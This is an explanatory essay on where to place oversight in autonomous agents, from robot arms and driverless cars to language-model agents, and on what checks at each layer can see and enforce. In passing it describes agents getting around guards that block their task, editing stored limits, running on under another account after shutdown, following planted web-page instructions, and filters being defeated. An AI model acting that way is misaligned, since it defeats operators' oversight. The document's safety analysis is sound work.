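# Placing oversight at the perception, decision, actuation or power layer of an agent

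## The four places where an agent can be overseen

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it, without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are autonomous agents, and so are language models that book flights through a browser. A factory robot is one to the extent that its program reacts to its sensors. Overseeing an agent means keeping it from doing harm while it runs. The devices people have built to do this range from fences with a switch in the gate to programs that check a command before it is sent, and it matters a lot which part of the agent a device acts on.

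An agent can be overseen at four layers. The perception layer is the sensors, incoming messages and processing that give the agent a picture of its situation. The decision layer turns that picture into an intended action, using a planner or a policy (the rule, often a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does). The actuation layer carries out the action, through motors or software commands for example, and the changed situation comes back to the perception layer as new input. The power layer is what the agent needs in order to run at all, including electricity, computing and the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that let a software agent into the systems it works with.

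At the perception layer, oversight changes what reaches the agent. For example, a program can discard a distance reading that contradicts those from two other sensors, or remove a suspicious passage from a web page before a language model reads it. At the decision layer, oversight targets the choice itself. Developers can train the policy to avoid certain actions, or have a second program examine a plan before the agent starts on it. At the actuation layer, a control sits between the agent's choice and its effect, such as a gateway that blocks any payment above a set sum. At the power layer, someone stops the agent without examining its choice, by opening the circuit breaker, shutting down the server or revoking its access key.

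The table covers three agents at each of the four layers. The entries for the robot arm draw on *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. The entries for the car draw largely on *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| Layer | Factory robot arm | Driverless car | Language-model agent with software tools |
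|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Joint encoders, limit switches, cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning, and the software that locates the car and other road users | The user's request, web pages, files, results that tools return |
| Decision | The program in the robot controller | Prediction of traffic, route and motion planning | The language model and its standing instructions |
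| Actuation | Joint motors, gripper or welding torch | Steering, brakes, propulsion | Tool calls, code execution, network requests |
| Power | Electricity, compressed air, hydraulic pressure | Battery or fuel, onboard computers | Servers, accounts, access keys |

The bottom right cell is the least clear-cut because the same administrator may control both actuation and power from the same screen. Withdrawing an agent's permission to send email limits what it can do, which is a matter of actuation, while closing the account it runs under stops the whole agent.

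### Where the layers come from

The first three layers come from early robotics. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s divided a mobile robot's control system into a sensing system that built a model of the world, a planner that decided what to do, and an execution system that did it. In this scheme, known as sense-plan-act, information flowed in only one direction. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and when one step went wrong, the robot continued with the next steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", because researchers had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop after it took a wrong turn.

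Newer accounts keep the same stages but no longer treat them as a one-way sequence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) describes perception, planning and control as components that run at the same time, each within a time budget. In its example, a planner that needs two seconds may be too slow for collision avoidance. A safeguard that needs two seconds to examine a command has the same problem.

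*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system by behavior instead of by stage. The lowest level avoids contact with objects, the next wanders around, a third explores, and higher levels build maps and make plans. Each level runs all the way from sensors to actuators, and a higher level takes over by suppressing the signals of a lower one. The lower levels react without planning, so they contain no plan for an overseer to check. Gat describes another arrangement, which three research groups reached more or less independently around 1990. It has a fast controller that reacts to sensors, a slow component that plans, and a sequencer between them. "Layer" there refers mainly to how far a component looks into the past or future.

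The fullest early model comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997) set out a first version for unmanned ground vehicles, and *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) extended it to mixed forces of manned and unmanned vehicles. The model repeats a loop of sensing, perception, a world model, behavior and action at eight levels. The lowest level sends signals to individual motors every 5 milliseconds, while the highest gives a battalion of 160 or more vehicles a 24-hour plan and revises it at least every two hours. Decisions happen at every level, and a check on the route does not cover the motor signals, so an instruction to "constrain the decision layer" is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

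None of these designs has a stage for power. Power is one of the four layers here because people can intervene there, even though no information is processed there. Feng and colleagues divide the same systems another way. They put the sensors, actuators and power supply together in a physical layer. The layers above it are a middleware layer (operating system, drivers and messaging between components), an algorithm layer (perception software, planning and control) and a cloud layer (updates, training data and shared models). They call this an analytical reference and "not the only decomposition".

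Feng and colleagues' single physical layer contains parts that the division by function assigns to perception, actuation and power, and their scheme puts a camera in a different layer from the software that interprets its images. Their scheme suits their aim of tracing how a fault or an attack travels through the machinery. The division by function is more useful for deciding where to place a safeguard, because tampering with what an agent knows is very different from cutting its current. However, Feng and colleagues point out that a pipeline of perception, planning and control leaves out the cloud and the data's life cycle. A poisoned training set, for instance, shapes the decision layer long before the agent is switched on. The division by function also assumes that the stages can be separated, which is doubtful for an end-to-end policy, a single learned model that maps raw inputs directly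 to actions.

### Filters, limits and interruptions

Interventions differ in how they work as well as where they act. A filter works case by case, passing, changing or dropping each sensor reading or command. Engineers use the term safety filter for one that monitors a running system and changes an intended action when it would lead to a specified failure. A limit is fixed in advance and applies in every case, such as a steel block that stops a joint from turning too far or a list of the only tools a software agent may call. An interruption stops the agent altogether.

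Engineering standards treat limits and stops separately. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one clause for stopping functions (emergency, protective and normal stops) and another for limiting motion by mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based or dynamic means. Real installations combine them. OSHA's manual calls for a maximum speed of 250 millimeters per second while a worker stands near the arm and teaches it a movement, but this limit applies only in manual mode. A scanner at the edge of the robot's workspace combines a sensor with an interruption, halting the arm when someone walks in. The scanner belongs to the layer where it takes effect, so it is a safeguard on actuation or power even though it includes a sensor.

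A filter has to judge each case, so it needs information about that case and time to use it. A limit needs neither while the agent runs, but it can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. The steel block also stops harmless movements beyond it, and a payment cap holds up a large legitimate invoice while letting a small fraudulent one through. For tool-using robots, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) recommends that operators specify which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's confirmation and which are forbidden, and that they enforce those boundaries at the interfaces to tools and controllers. If operators instead rely on the agent's own explanation to infer that it stayed within bounds, they leave enforcement to the agent they are overseeing.

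An interruption needs a trigger and a safe state, which is a condition the system can be put into and left in without causing harm. The usual example is standing still, which is often safe for a robot arm on a factory floor, but cutting the arm's power does not guarantee a safe state. OSHA warns that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop an arm onto a worker, and that capacitors, springs and pressurized cylinders hold energy that can still do harm. Stopping a car is safe in a parking bay but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. A software agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

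Whether a state is safe thus depends on the timing as well as the machine, and an agent can complete its task and still end in an unsafe state. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* includes hazards that persist after nominal success in its list of risk situations. An example would be a kitchen robot that cooks the meal but leaves the stove on.

### Bypassed by whom

A safeguard fails whenever harm gets past it. This failure is called a bypass, whether or not anyone intended it, and it has four sources.

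Faults are the oldest concern. A component wears out, software contains an error, or electromagnetic interference disturbs a signal. Outsiders are people with no legitimate role in the system who attack it on purpose. Feng and colleagues describe an intruder's program that joins the messaging network inside a robot without having to identify itself, publishes a false speed command and drives a motor beyond its safe range. The planning software never handles that command, so a check on the plan cannot catch it. A fault and an attack can produce the same symptom. A lidar sensor may report an obstacle that is not there because of a stray reflection or because somebody aimed a laser at it.

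The people who run the system are the third source, and accidents with factory robots suggest they are an important one. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when workers are within reach of the arm. In one case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Nothing had broken, but the clean sensor sent its signal, and the arm resumed its path and struck the worker. The manual also lists time pressure as a separate hazard, because people in a hurry to restart production skip steps.

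The fourth source is the agent itself. An arm that repeats a fixed program does not search for ways around a guard, but an agent that learns from reward might find one, and so might a language model that tries commands until something works. The agent need not be hostile. If the guard blocks the task, getting around it is part of finishing the task. Older designs left this source out. Albus and colleagues wrote that the cost functions in their architecture assure that vehicles "will always obey direct orders from human commanders", which treats obedience as settled by the design.

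Other lists also have gaps, which reflect the experience of whoever wrote them. In OSHA's manual, "unauthorized access" means a worker stepping into the robot's space. ISO's robot standard added cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 edition. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* includes adversaries and agents that deviate from the intended action among its four main risk situations, but not operators who switch off a guard.

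Which safeguard is hardest to bypass depends on who might bypass it. A robot arm might have three safeguards: a steel block bolted to a joint, a limit on the joint's angle stored in the controller's software, and a main switch that a maintenance worker turns off and padlocks before reaching in (lockout/tagout). An intruder on the factory's network would find the block and padlock much harder to bypass, because no message can move them, whereas someone with access to the controller can change the stored limit. Against the factory's own staff, the stored limit can be more reliable than the padlock, which works only if someone uses it. OSHA describes a worker who accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing the robot, which then struck the colleague's hand. Proper lockout would have prevented the accident. The stored limit stays in place without anyone having to remember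 it each day, but people do change such settings. The manual suggests comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has altered them since the last inspection.

If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it about once in a million times. That estimate is useful for random faults, but it offers little assurance against an attacker who can blind both sensors at once. When the threat is the agent itself, protection depends on what the agent can access. A software limit that has held for years on an arm with a fixed program would give little protection against a language-model agent with permission to edit the file where the limit is stored.

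## What a check at a given point can see and enforce

Computer security has long had the problem of safeguards that the controlled program can switch off. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user who could write programs could also write one that disabled the operating system's protections. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) recommended a defense built around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list amounts to a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The tool permissions of a language-model agent have much the same form.

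### Three demands on a checkpoint

Anderson requires the checking mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyze and test completely. In the second volume of the study, Anderson equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. These requirements depend on each other. If some programs may skip the check, security also depends on those programs, so they too must be tamper-proof and small.

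The study applies this to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself was not a suitable monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Test teams had also broken into it several times. Anderson gives such tests little weight as evidence of security, since a team that fails to get in has shown only that it found no flaw.

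For a check to run every time, it must cover every route through the agent. A filter on web pages misses a language-model agent's other inputs, such as files and tool results. A check on plans misses whatever the agent does without a plan, and the lower levels of Brooks's robot acted without one. The routes converge at the actuation layer. A robot arm moves things only through its motors, so one check there can cover all its actions, provided that no other program can send the motors commands. The routes converge less for a software agent that can run its own code, which might send the same message through an email tool, a script or a web form. At the power layer, every action depends on the power supply, but a backup battery or a second copy of the agent under another account can keep the agent running after someone turns off the switch.

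A check can resist tampering only if it is separate from what it checks. Safety training is not separate, because its results are stored in the same weights as the rest of the policy, and later training can change both. A program that filters sensor data can run on its own computer, but outsiders can still influence its input by writing the web pages the agent reads or dazzling its camera. Operators can run a gateway for tool calls on a machine the agent has no credentials for, and they can install a circuit breaker that no message can operate.

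Checks at the lower layers tend to be small enough for engineers to test thoroughly, as with a circuit breaker or a fixed speed limit. Checks that deal with meaning, such as whether a web page contains a trick or a plan is sensible, increasingly rely on learned models with billions of parameters, which nobody can verify in Anderson's sense.

Even when a reference monitor works perfectly, its permission grid determines whether an agent may send email, not whether a particular email is a good idea. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a web page may do harm without exceeding its permissions.

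### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor can go beyond fixed permissions and take the agent's earlier steps into account. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

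1. The rule judges each run by itself. A set of runs satisfies the rule exactly when every run σ in the set passes a test P(σ).
2. If a partial run τ fails the test, every continuation of τ fails too. The program might stop at τ, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. If a run fails, some finite beginning of it already fails. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt the program.

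Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. They state that some specified bad thing never happens. The term is narrower than the everyday sense of safety, and a program that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, and the monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. "A customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property, because no partial run proves that the service will never come. The monitor can block the seller from doing anything else after payment, but the seller can still stop without providing the service. Rules about leaking information fail the first condition, because an output reveals a secret only if a different secret would have changed the output, and a single run can't show that.

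The theorem likewise does not cover the kitchen robot that cooks the meal and leaves the stove on. A halting monitor can keep the robot from lighting the stove, but stopping the robot will not turn the stove off, so harm from leaving something undone needs another remedy. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) had reached a similar conclusion less formally: a small, separate kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur.

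A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Robots constantly have this problem, since halting the controller does not stop momentum, gravity or pedestrians. Basin and colleagues (2012) therefore separated the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, extended this distinction to several degrees of control.

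The monitor must also recognize the steps its rules cover. The rule about messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including, as Schneider notes, ways buried deep in the system. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, object to filters on a software agent's finished commands because the designers have to anticipate every violation. They instead give forbidden commands zero probability while the language model is still writing them, but someone still has to specify which commands are forbidden. Each of their rules also tests a single action, so it cannot express "no message after reading a file".

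### Replacing and delaying actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also drop actions, insert them, or do both (edit automata). It requires that a monitor's output always obey the rule, and that a run which already obeyed the rule keep its meaning. The second requirement excludes a monitor that enforces every rule by blocking everything.

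How much the extra powers add depends on timing. If the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it looks at the next, and the program might do anything, then all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. They can't enforce a rule that a partial run may break and a later step repair, because the monitor has to alter the partial run in case the program stops there, which spoils a run that would have turned out fine. Schneider had called substituting an acceptable step "not materially different" from halting, and the theorem supports this view under these conditions.

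An edit automaton, a monitor that can hold actions back, can enforce any rule that a computer can test on a finite run. It stores the actions until the sequence satisfies the rule and then releases them together. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, a customer who takes apples must pay for them, so the monitor withholds "take" until "pay" arrives and then issues both. A monitor can likewise hold a software agent's emails in an outbox and its database changes until a final commit. This doesn't work for actions that can't be delayed, such as a braking command or a tool call whose result the agent needs for its next step.

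A monitor can also enforce more if another part of the system already restricts what the program does. Suppose the kitchen robot's design guarantees that every run ends with a "finished" signal. If the robot has left the stove on, a monitor that can insert commands could then turn it off just before passing on that signal.

### Knowledge at the end points

This assumes that someone can write the rule in terms of the steps the monitor observes. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why that often fails at the lower levels of a computer network. They argue that the network cannot completely provide some functions by itself, because those functions need the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends. Their example is a file transfer, in which one computer reads a file from disk, packages it and sends it, and another unpacks it and writes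 it to disk. Even a network that never loses a bit cannot guarantee a correct copy, because the disk or the packaging software may introduce an error. The applications still have to compare the copy with the original. Checks inside the network can save time, but they cannot replace that comparison.

The point about knowledge carries over to safety. A payment gateway with a spending cap has no information about whether the company ordered the goods, just as the network has none about what was on the disk. The advice to move the function upward carries over less well. The applications at the ends of a file transfer are designed to produce a correct copy, but the upper end of an agent is the policy itself, and a check that relies on the policy fails when the policy is the source of the harm. A file transfer can also start again after a failed comparison, whereas a robot cannot undo a collision.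 A partial check at a low level may therefore be the only one that acts before the damage, so its use is not limited to saving time.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn that designers must identify the end points carefully. For a robot, one end point is the person it might injure, and the components nearest that person are the motors and brakes.

### The hot pan

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which neither a motor limit nor a plan check is enough. A household robot that plans with a language model is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks in and heads toward its path. A limiter on the torque, or turning force, of the arm's motors can't detect the danger, because the pan weighs the same hot or cold and the child exerts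 no force on the arm before contact. A plan checker with access to the camera images has the information but may act too late. Even at OSHA's teaching limit of 250 millimeters per second, the arm moves half a meter during a two-second check.

A check that intervenes in time can still go wrong. In Kim and colleagues' scenario, a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes mid-motion, still holding the hot pan, while the child keeps walking. Stopping is always acceptable in Schneider's model because a halted program takes no further steps, but in the kitchen the child could still be burned after the robot stops.

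Their solution is to translate the hazard into something a lower layer can enforce. The monitoring software draws a keep-out region around the child and updates it as the child moves. For a hazard of collision alone, the region might have a radius of 0.3 meters. For the hot pan the radius becomes 1.0 meter, and a safety filter on the motor commands has to maintain

distance between pan and child ≥ 1.0 m

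at every moment. The filter needs no information about heat or children to do this. It slows the arm and steers it to a spot farther away, where the robot can put the pan down. The plan checker lets the robot continue as long as the filter can confirm that it will keep the distance, and it rejects the plan or asks a person only when the filter cannot. Because the plan checker may be slow, Kim and colleagues also suggest letting the filter make cautious adjustments while the checker finishes.

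This is a worked illustration with example distances, not an experiment, but it shows that translation can produce a safety property, since any breach of the new rule happens at a definite moment. The filter can observe the child's movements but not control them, so it cannot keep the distance if the child runs toward the pan faster than the arm can retreat. It also relies on the vision system, and if that system mistakes the hot pan for a cold one, the filter will enforce 0.3 meters without detecting the error. The distance rule also does not cover a hot pan left on the counter where the child can reach it later.

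Other hazards vary in how easily they translate into rules a filter can enforce. In a second example from Kim and colleagues, a warehouse robot is unsure exactly where an object is. The monitoring software tells the filter how the uncertainty varies by direction, rather than sending a single confidence score. The filter then adds a margin of 8 centimeters in the direction where the error could be largest and 2 centimeters where it is smallest. For a software agent, doubts about an invoice could become a rule to pay only accounts already on the supplier list. An insulting email can't be reduced to a simple rule like this, because any check that catches it has to assess what the text means.

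All this suggests a trade-off in which checks close to the agent's reasoning have more information about what an action means, while checks close to its motors, tools or power supply have more control over what happens. If this is right, safeguards at the decision layer should fail mainly because something bypasses them or they act too late. Safeguards at the actuation and power layers should fail mainly by letting through harmful actions that look ordinary, or by stopping the agent at a bad moment. The claim looks weakest for software agents, where a gateway on outgoing email, for example, has access to the full text of every message and can also block it. The claim would also be much weaker if low-level safeguards turned out to fail mostly because people had switched them off.

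## Perception: checking what the agent senses or reads

A check at the perception layer runs before the agent chooses an action. It can therefore prevent harm that starts with a bad input, but it has to classify the input without information about what the agent will do with it. Most of these checks discard suspect data or make the agent slow down or stop, though an operator might also halt an agent by feeding it simulated inputs.

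### Inputs unlike the training data

A neural network that recognizes objects in camera images produces an output for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. That output may be wrong but look no different from a correct one. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far an input lies from the training data. One common design is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs the kinds of images it was trained on well, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image, and the system switches to another way of perceiving, slows down or stops.

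Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, put a detector of this general kind into a Volkswagen ID.3 test car. In a parking lot, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians, but none lying on the ground. The detector flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the event. The researchers then retrained the recognition model on the recording. On the second run, the model recognized the person as a pedestrian, so the detector did not flag the scene or trigger an emergency stop.

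The detector thus measures unfamiliarity, not danger. The person was in as much danger on the second run as on the first, but protection now depended on the rest of the car responding properly to a pedestrian. A cyclist doing a wheelie, however, would raise a flag even at a safe distance. Developers have to choose a threshold that balances stopping for harmless oddities against missing real surprises. These tests involved a few staged scenes, so they don't provide rates of misses or false alarms.

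Because stopping is not always safe, the design also includes a fallback that uses no learned models. It groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A person lying down may not fit the cylinder either. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to this fallback.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes the switching in more detail for an uncrewed aircraft rolling down a simulated runway. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the center line and which way it points. A monitor made of conventional software, which engineers can certify separately, checks whether the network still meets its safety and performance requirements. If it doesn't, the system switches to a second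 network that does, or to a conventional fallback if neither network qualifies. An abrupt change of signal might damage the aircraft, and a borderline case could make the system switch back and forth, so the design makes each transition gradual and includes rules against repeated switching.

### Sensors that check each other

A second sensor provides a check on the first that does not depend on what the training data contained. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor for a driverless car with a camera, lidar and radar. The software for each sensor produces a list of obstacles, and a fusion program combines the three lists into a fourth. Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor compares each of the six pairs of lists within the area that both cover. It tests whether the lists contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are less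 than 2.5 meters apart, and whether they have the same type.

A failed test shows only that at least one of the two lists is wrong. The monitor combines all 18 results to find out which. If the camera disagrees with both the radar and the lidar while those two agree, a camera fault is the simplest explanation. One version of the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. Another learns from examples how common each fault is and how often each test is wrong, then estimates the most likely set of faults.

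Test results can reliably identify only a limited number of simultaneous faults. Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the results always identify the faults correctly when there are no more than κ of them. For their car, κ is 5 if every test fails exactly when something it checks is faulty. It drops to 3 if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty, as when two sensors miss the same obstacle. Tests that may pass despite any fault are the easiest to build, but with them κ is 0, so even a single fault may not be identified correctly.

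The researchers tested the monitor in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. With the learned probabilities, it found about 67% of the specific faults that occurred, and about 85% of those it reported were real. Detecting only that something was wrong was easier, and most versions found over 80% of the faulty cases, with more than 90% of their alarms correct.

In a further scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was moving at 8.43 meters per second and could brake at 6 meters per second squared, so stopping would have taken

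8.43 / 6 ≈ 1.4 seconds.

But the deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped, though the deer was still in front of the car. The alarm resumed only when the radar detected the deer again. The monitor diagnoses faults and other software handles the response, so a designer would still have to decide whether the car should brake at the first alarm or resume its course when the alarm ends.

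Later work also compares sensor readings with predictions. When a camera and a radar disagree and there is no third sensor, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones and the car's own motion. The sensor that differs more from the prediction is more likely to be at fault. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes a learned model's estimate of another vehicle's position, size and heading, calculates the radar reflections such a vehicle should produce, and measures how much the real reflections differ.

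Other designs specify how the system responds to a mismatch. On the racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a moderate gap between a sensor's reading and its predicted value puts the car into a degraded mode. The car makes an emergency stop if the gaps for satellite positioning and lidar both exceed a higher, critical threshold, but not if only one does. Aslam and colleagues' test car is more cautious. When they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road, the camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model found no vehicle. The car stopped without determining which model was right. To avoid stopping for every mismatch, it compares only objects inside a zone calculated from its speed, steering angle and braking distance.

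All these comparisons work best when sensors fail independently, and the one-in-a-million estimate for two sensors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand depends on it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, describes several kinds of fault that can violate this assumption. Software may delay or freeze the data before anything compares them. A misaligned sensor still appears to work normally while it places every object slightly out of position. Damage and weather can also combine, as when moisture enters a cracked lens and the condensation produces an image that resembles ordinary clutter. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines that simulate such faults in recorded data, but they have not yet measured how well existing cars would handle them.

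### A person near the robot

A factory robot can avoid most of these difficulties because its safeguard needs much less information. The safeguard has to measure how close the nearest person is, and it can treat anything that enters the area as a person. This method, called speed and separation monitoring, acts on the motors, but its success depends mainly on the sensing. The rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the 2025 edition of ISO's robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporates the specification's content.

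In the installations that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field around the robot. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person, *d*₀ the edge of the protective field and *d*₁ the edge of the warning field, then between the two edges the robot moves at

v = v_nom × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀),

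where v_nom is its normal speed. It runs at full speed while the warning field is clear, at half speed when a person is midway between the edges, and stops when someone enters the protective field.

The protective field must be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum, called the protective separation distance, as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

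*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives an example using a small arm, the UR5. A person approaches at 0.8 meters per second while the arm moves toward them at 0.3 meters per second. The controller takes 0.08 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.15 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
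| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 m |
| C | How far a hand, for example, can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Assumed for this sensor | 0.080 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Assumed | 0.020 m |
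| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.020 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 0.35 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, and the speed of 0.8 meters per second is assumed from the small size of the workspace. When a system does not measure how fast people move, the usual value is 1.6 meters per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces that figure to another standard, ISO 13855. At 1.6 meters per second, S_h doubles to 0.368 meters and the protective separation distance grows to 0.53 meters. Even that would be too short for someone running toward the arm. A shorter distance avoids unnecessary slowdowns, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which gives designers a reason to prefer optimistic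 values.

The measurement's simplicity also makes certification practical. Engineers can test a scanner and its stop circuit against the reliability levels in ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls on machinery. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* instead uses learned models to locate people, so that the robot can move faster whenever every part of their bodies is far enough away. This saves time but brings back the risk that a model fails to recognize someone in an unusual posture.

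The formula has no term for what the robot is carrying, so it gives the same distance for a sponge as for the hot pan in Kim and colleagues' kitchen, where the child needed a full meter of clearance.

### Classifiers for a language model's input

A language-model agent takes in text, and no scanner can measure how close a request is to being dangerous. Developers therefore train classifiers, models that score a text for harmful content. The best-documented ones come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes their training, which starts from a "constitution", a written description of which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed. The developers use it to generate many artificial training examples, and they add a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers learn to let ordinary requests through. One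 classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the model's answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges the answer together with the request, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. It works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's own internal activations. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to the second stage, a separate classifier based on a small Claude model. The system then blocks or allows the exchange according to a weighted average of the two scores:

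final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Both systems target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a later build of the 2025 design, which makes the comparison fairer.

| | 2025 system as first reported | 2025 design, later build | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious holes found per 1,000 attack attempts | n/a | 0.0187 | 0.005 |
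| Share of real-world queries refused | 0.38% | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23% of the cost of running the model | Baseline | 3.5% of the baseline |

In a million queries, the first system would have refused 3,800 and the newest would refuse 500, some of them presumably harmful. The later build of the old design had already made most of that improvement. The new design's larger advance is its lower compute use. It uses 3.5% as much compute as the old classifiers, so if those still added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

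To measure how many harmful requests the system stopped, the researchers replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information. The probe alone let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed, and adding the small classifier lowered the figure further. Recorded attacks are an easy test because nobody had adapted them to the new defense, so the researchers also had people attack the complete system, for an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. One attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and none got them for all eight. Still, determined outsiders have defeated filters of this kind, including an intermediate version of Anthropic's.

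The newer system is only partly a check on perception, because it also uses the model's internal state and its answer, which belong to the decision layer. Using them made the system harder to defeat and reduced the compute it needs. But the system also lost some of the separation that Anderson asked for, because the probe depends on activations from the model it guards, and retraining that model could change them.

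These measurements cover conversations between a user and an assistant. An agent also reads web pages, files and tool results, where the danger is often an instruction planted for the agent to follow. Developers can train a classifier for such text in much the same way, but the 0.05% and 1.4% figures are weak evidence of how well it would perform. A false alarm in a conversation annoys the user whose question is refused, whereas one that removes a page of a contract may leave an agent working from the remaining pages.

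### Harmless inputs and shared errors

An agent may do harm even when its sensors work perfectly and every message it reads is innocent. Feng and colleagues note that an instruction without any harmful language can lead a robot to a dangerous action, since checking the text does not check the movement. "Put the pan on the counter" is an ordinary request, but it can become dangerous if a child walks in. "Send the customer list to this address" is fine if the address belongs to the company's accountant. The danger depends on the input, the situation and the action together, and a check on the input has access to at most the first two.

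To reduce false alarms, the monitor in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) triggers only when a perception error puts the car's planned motion at significant risk. Failing to detect a parked car two streets away, for example, would not set it off. Such a monitor needs access to the planner's output and has to run again whenever the plan changes.

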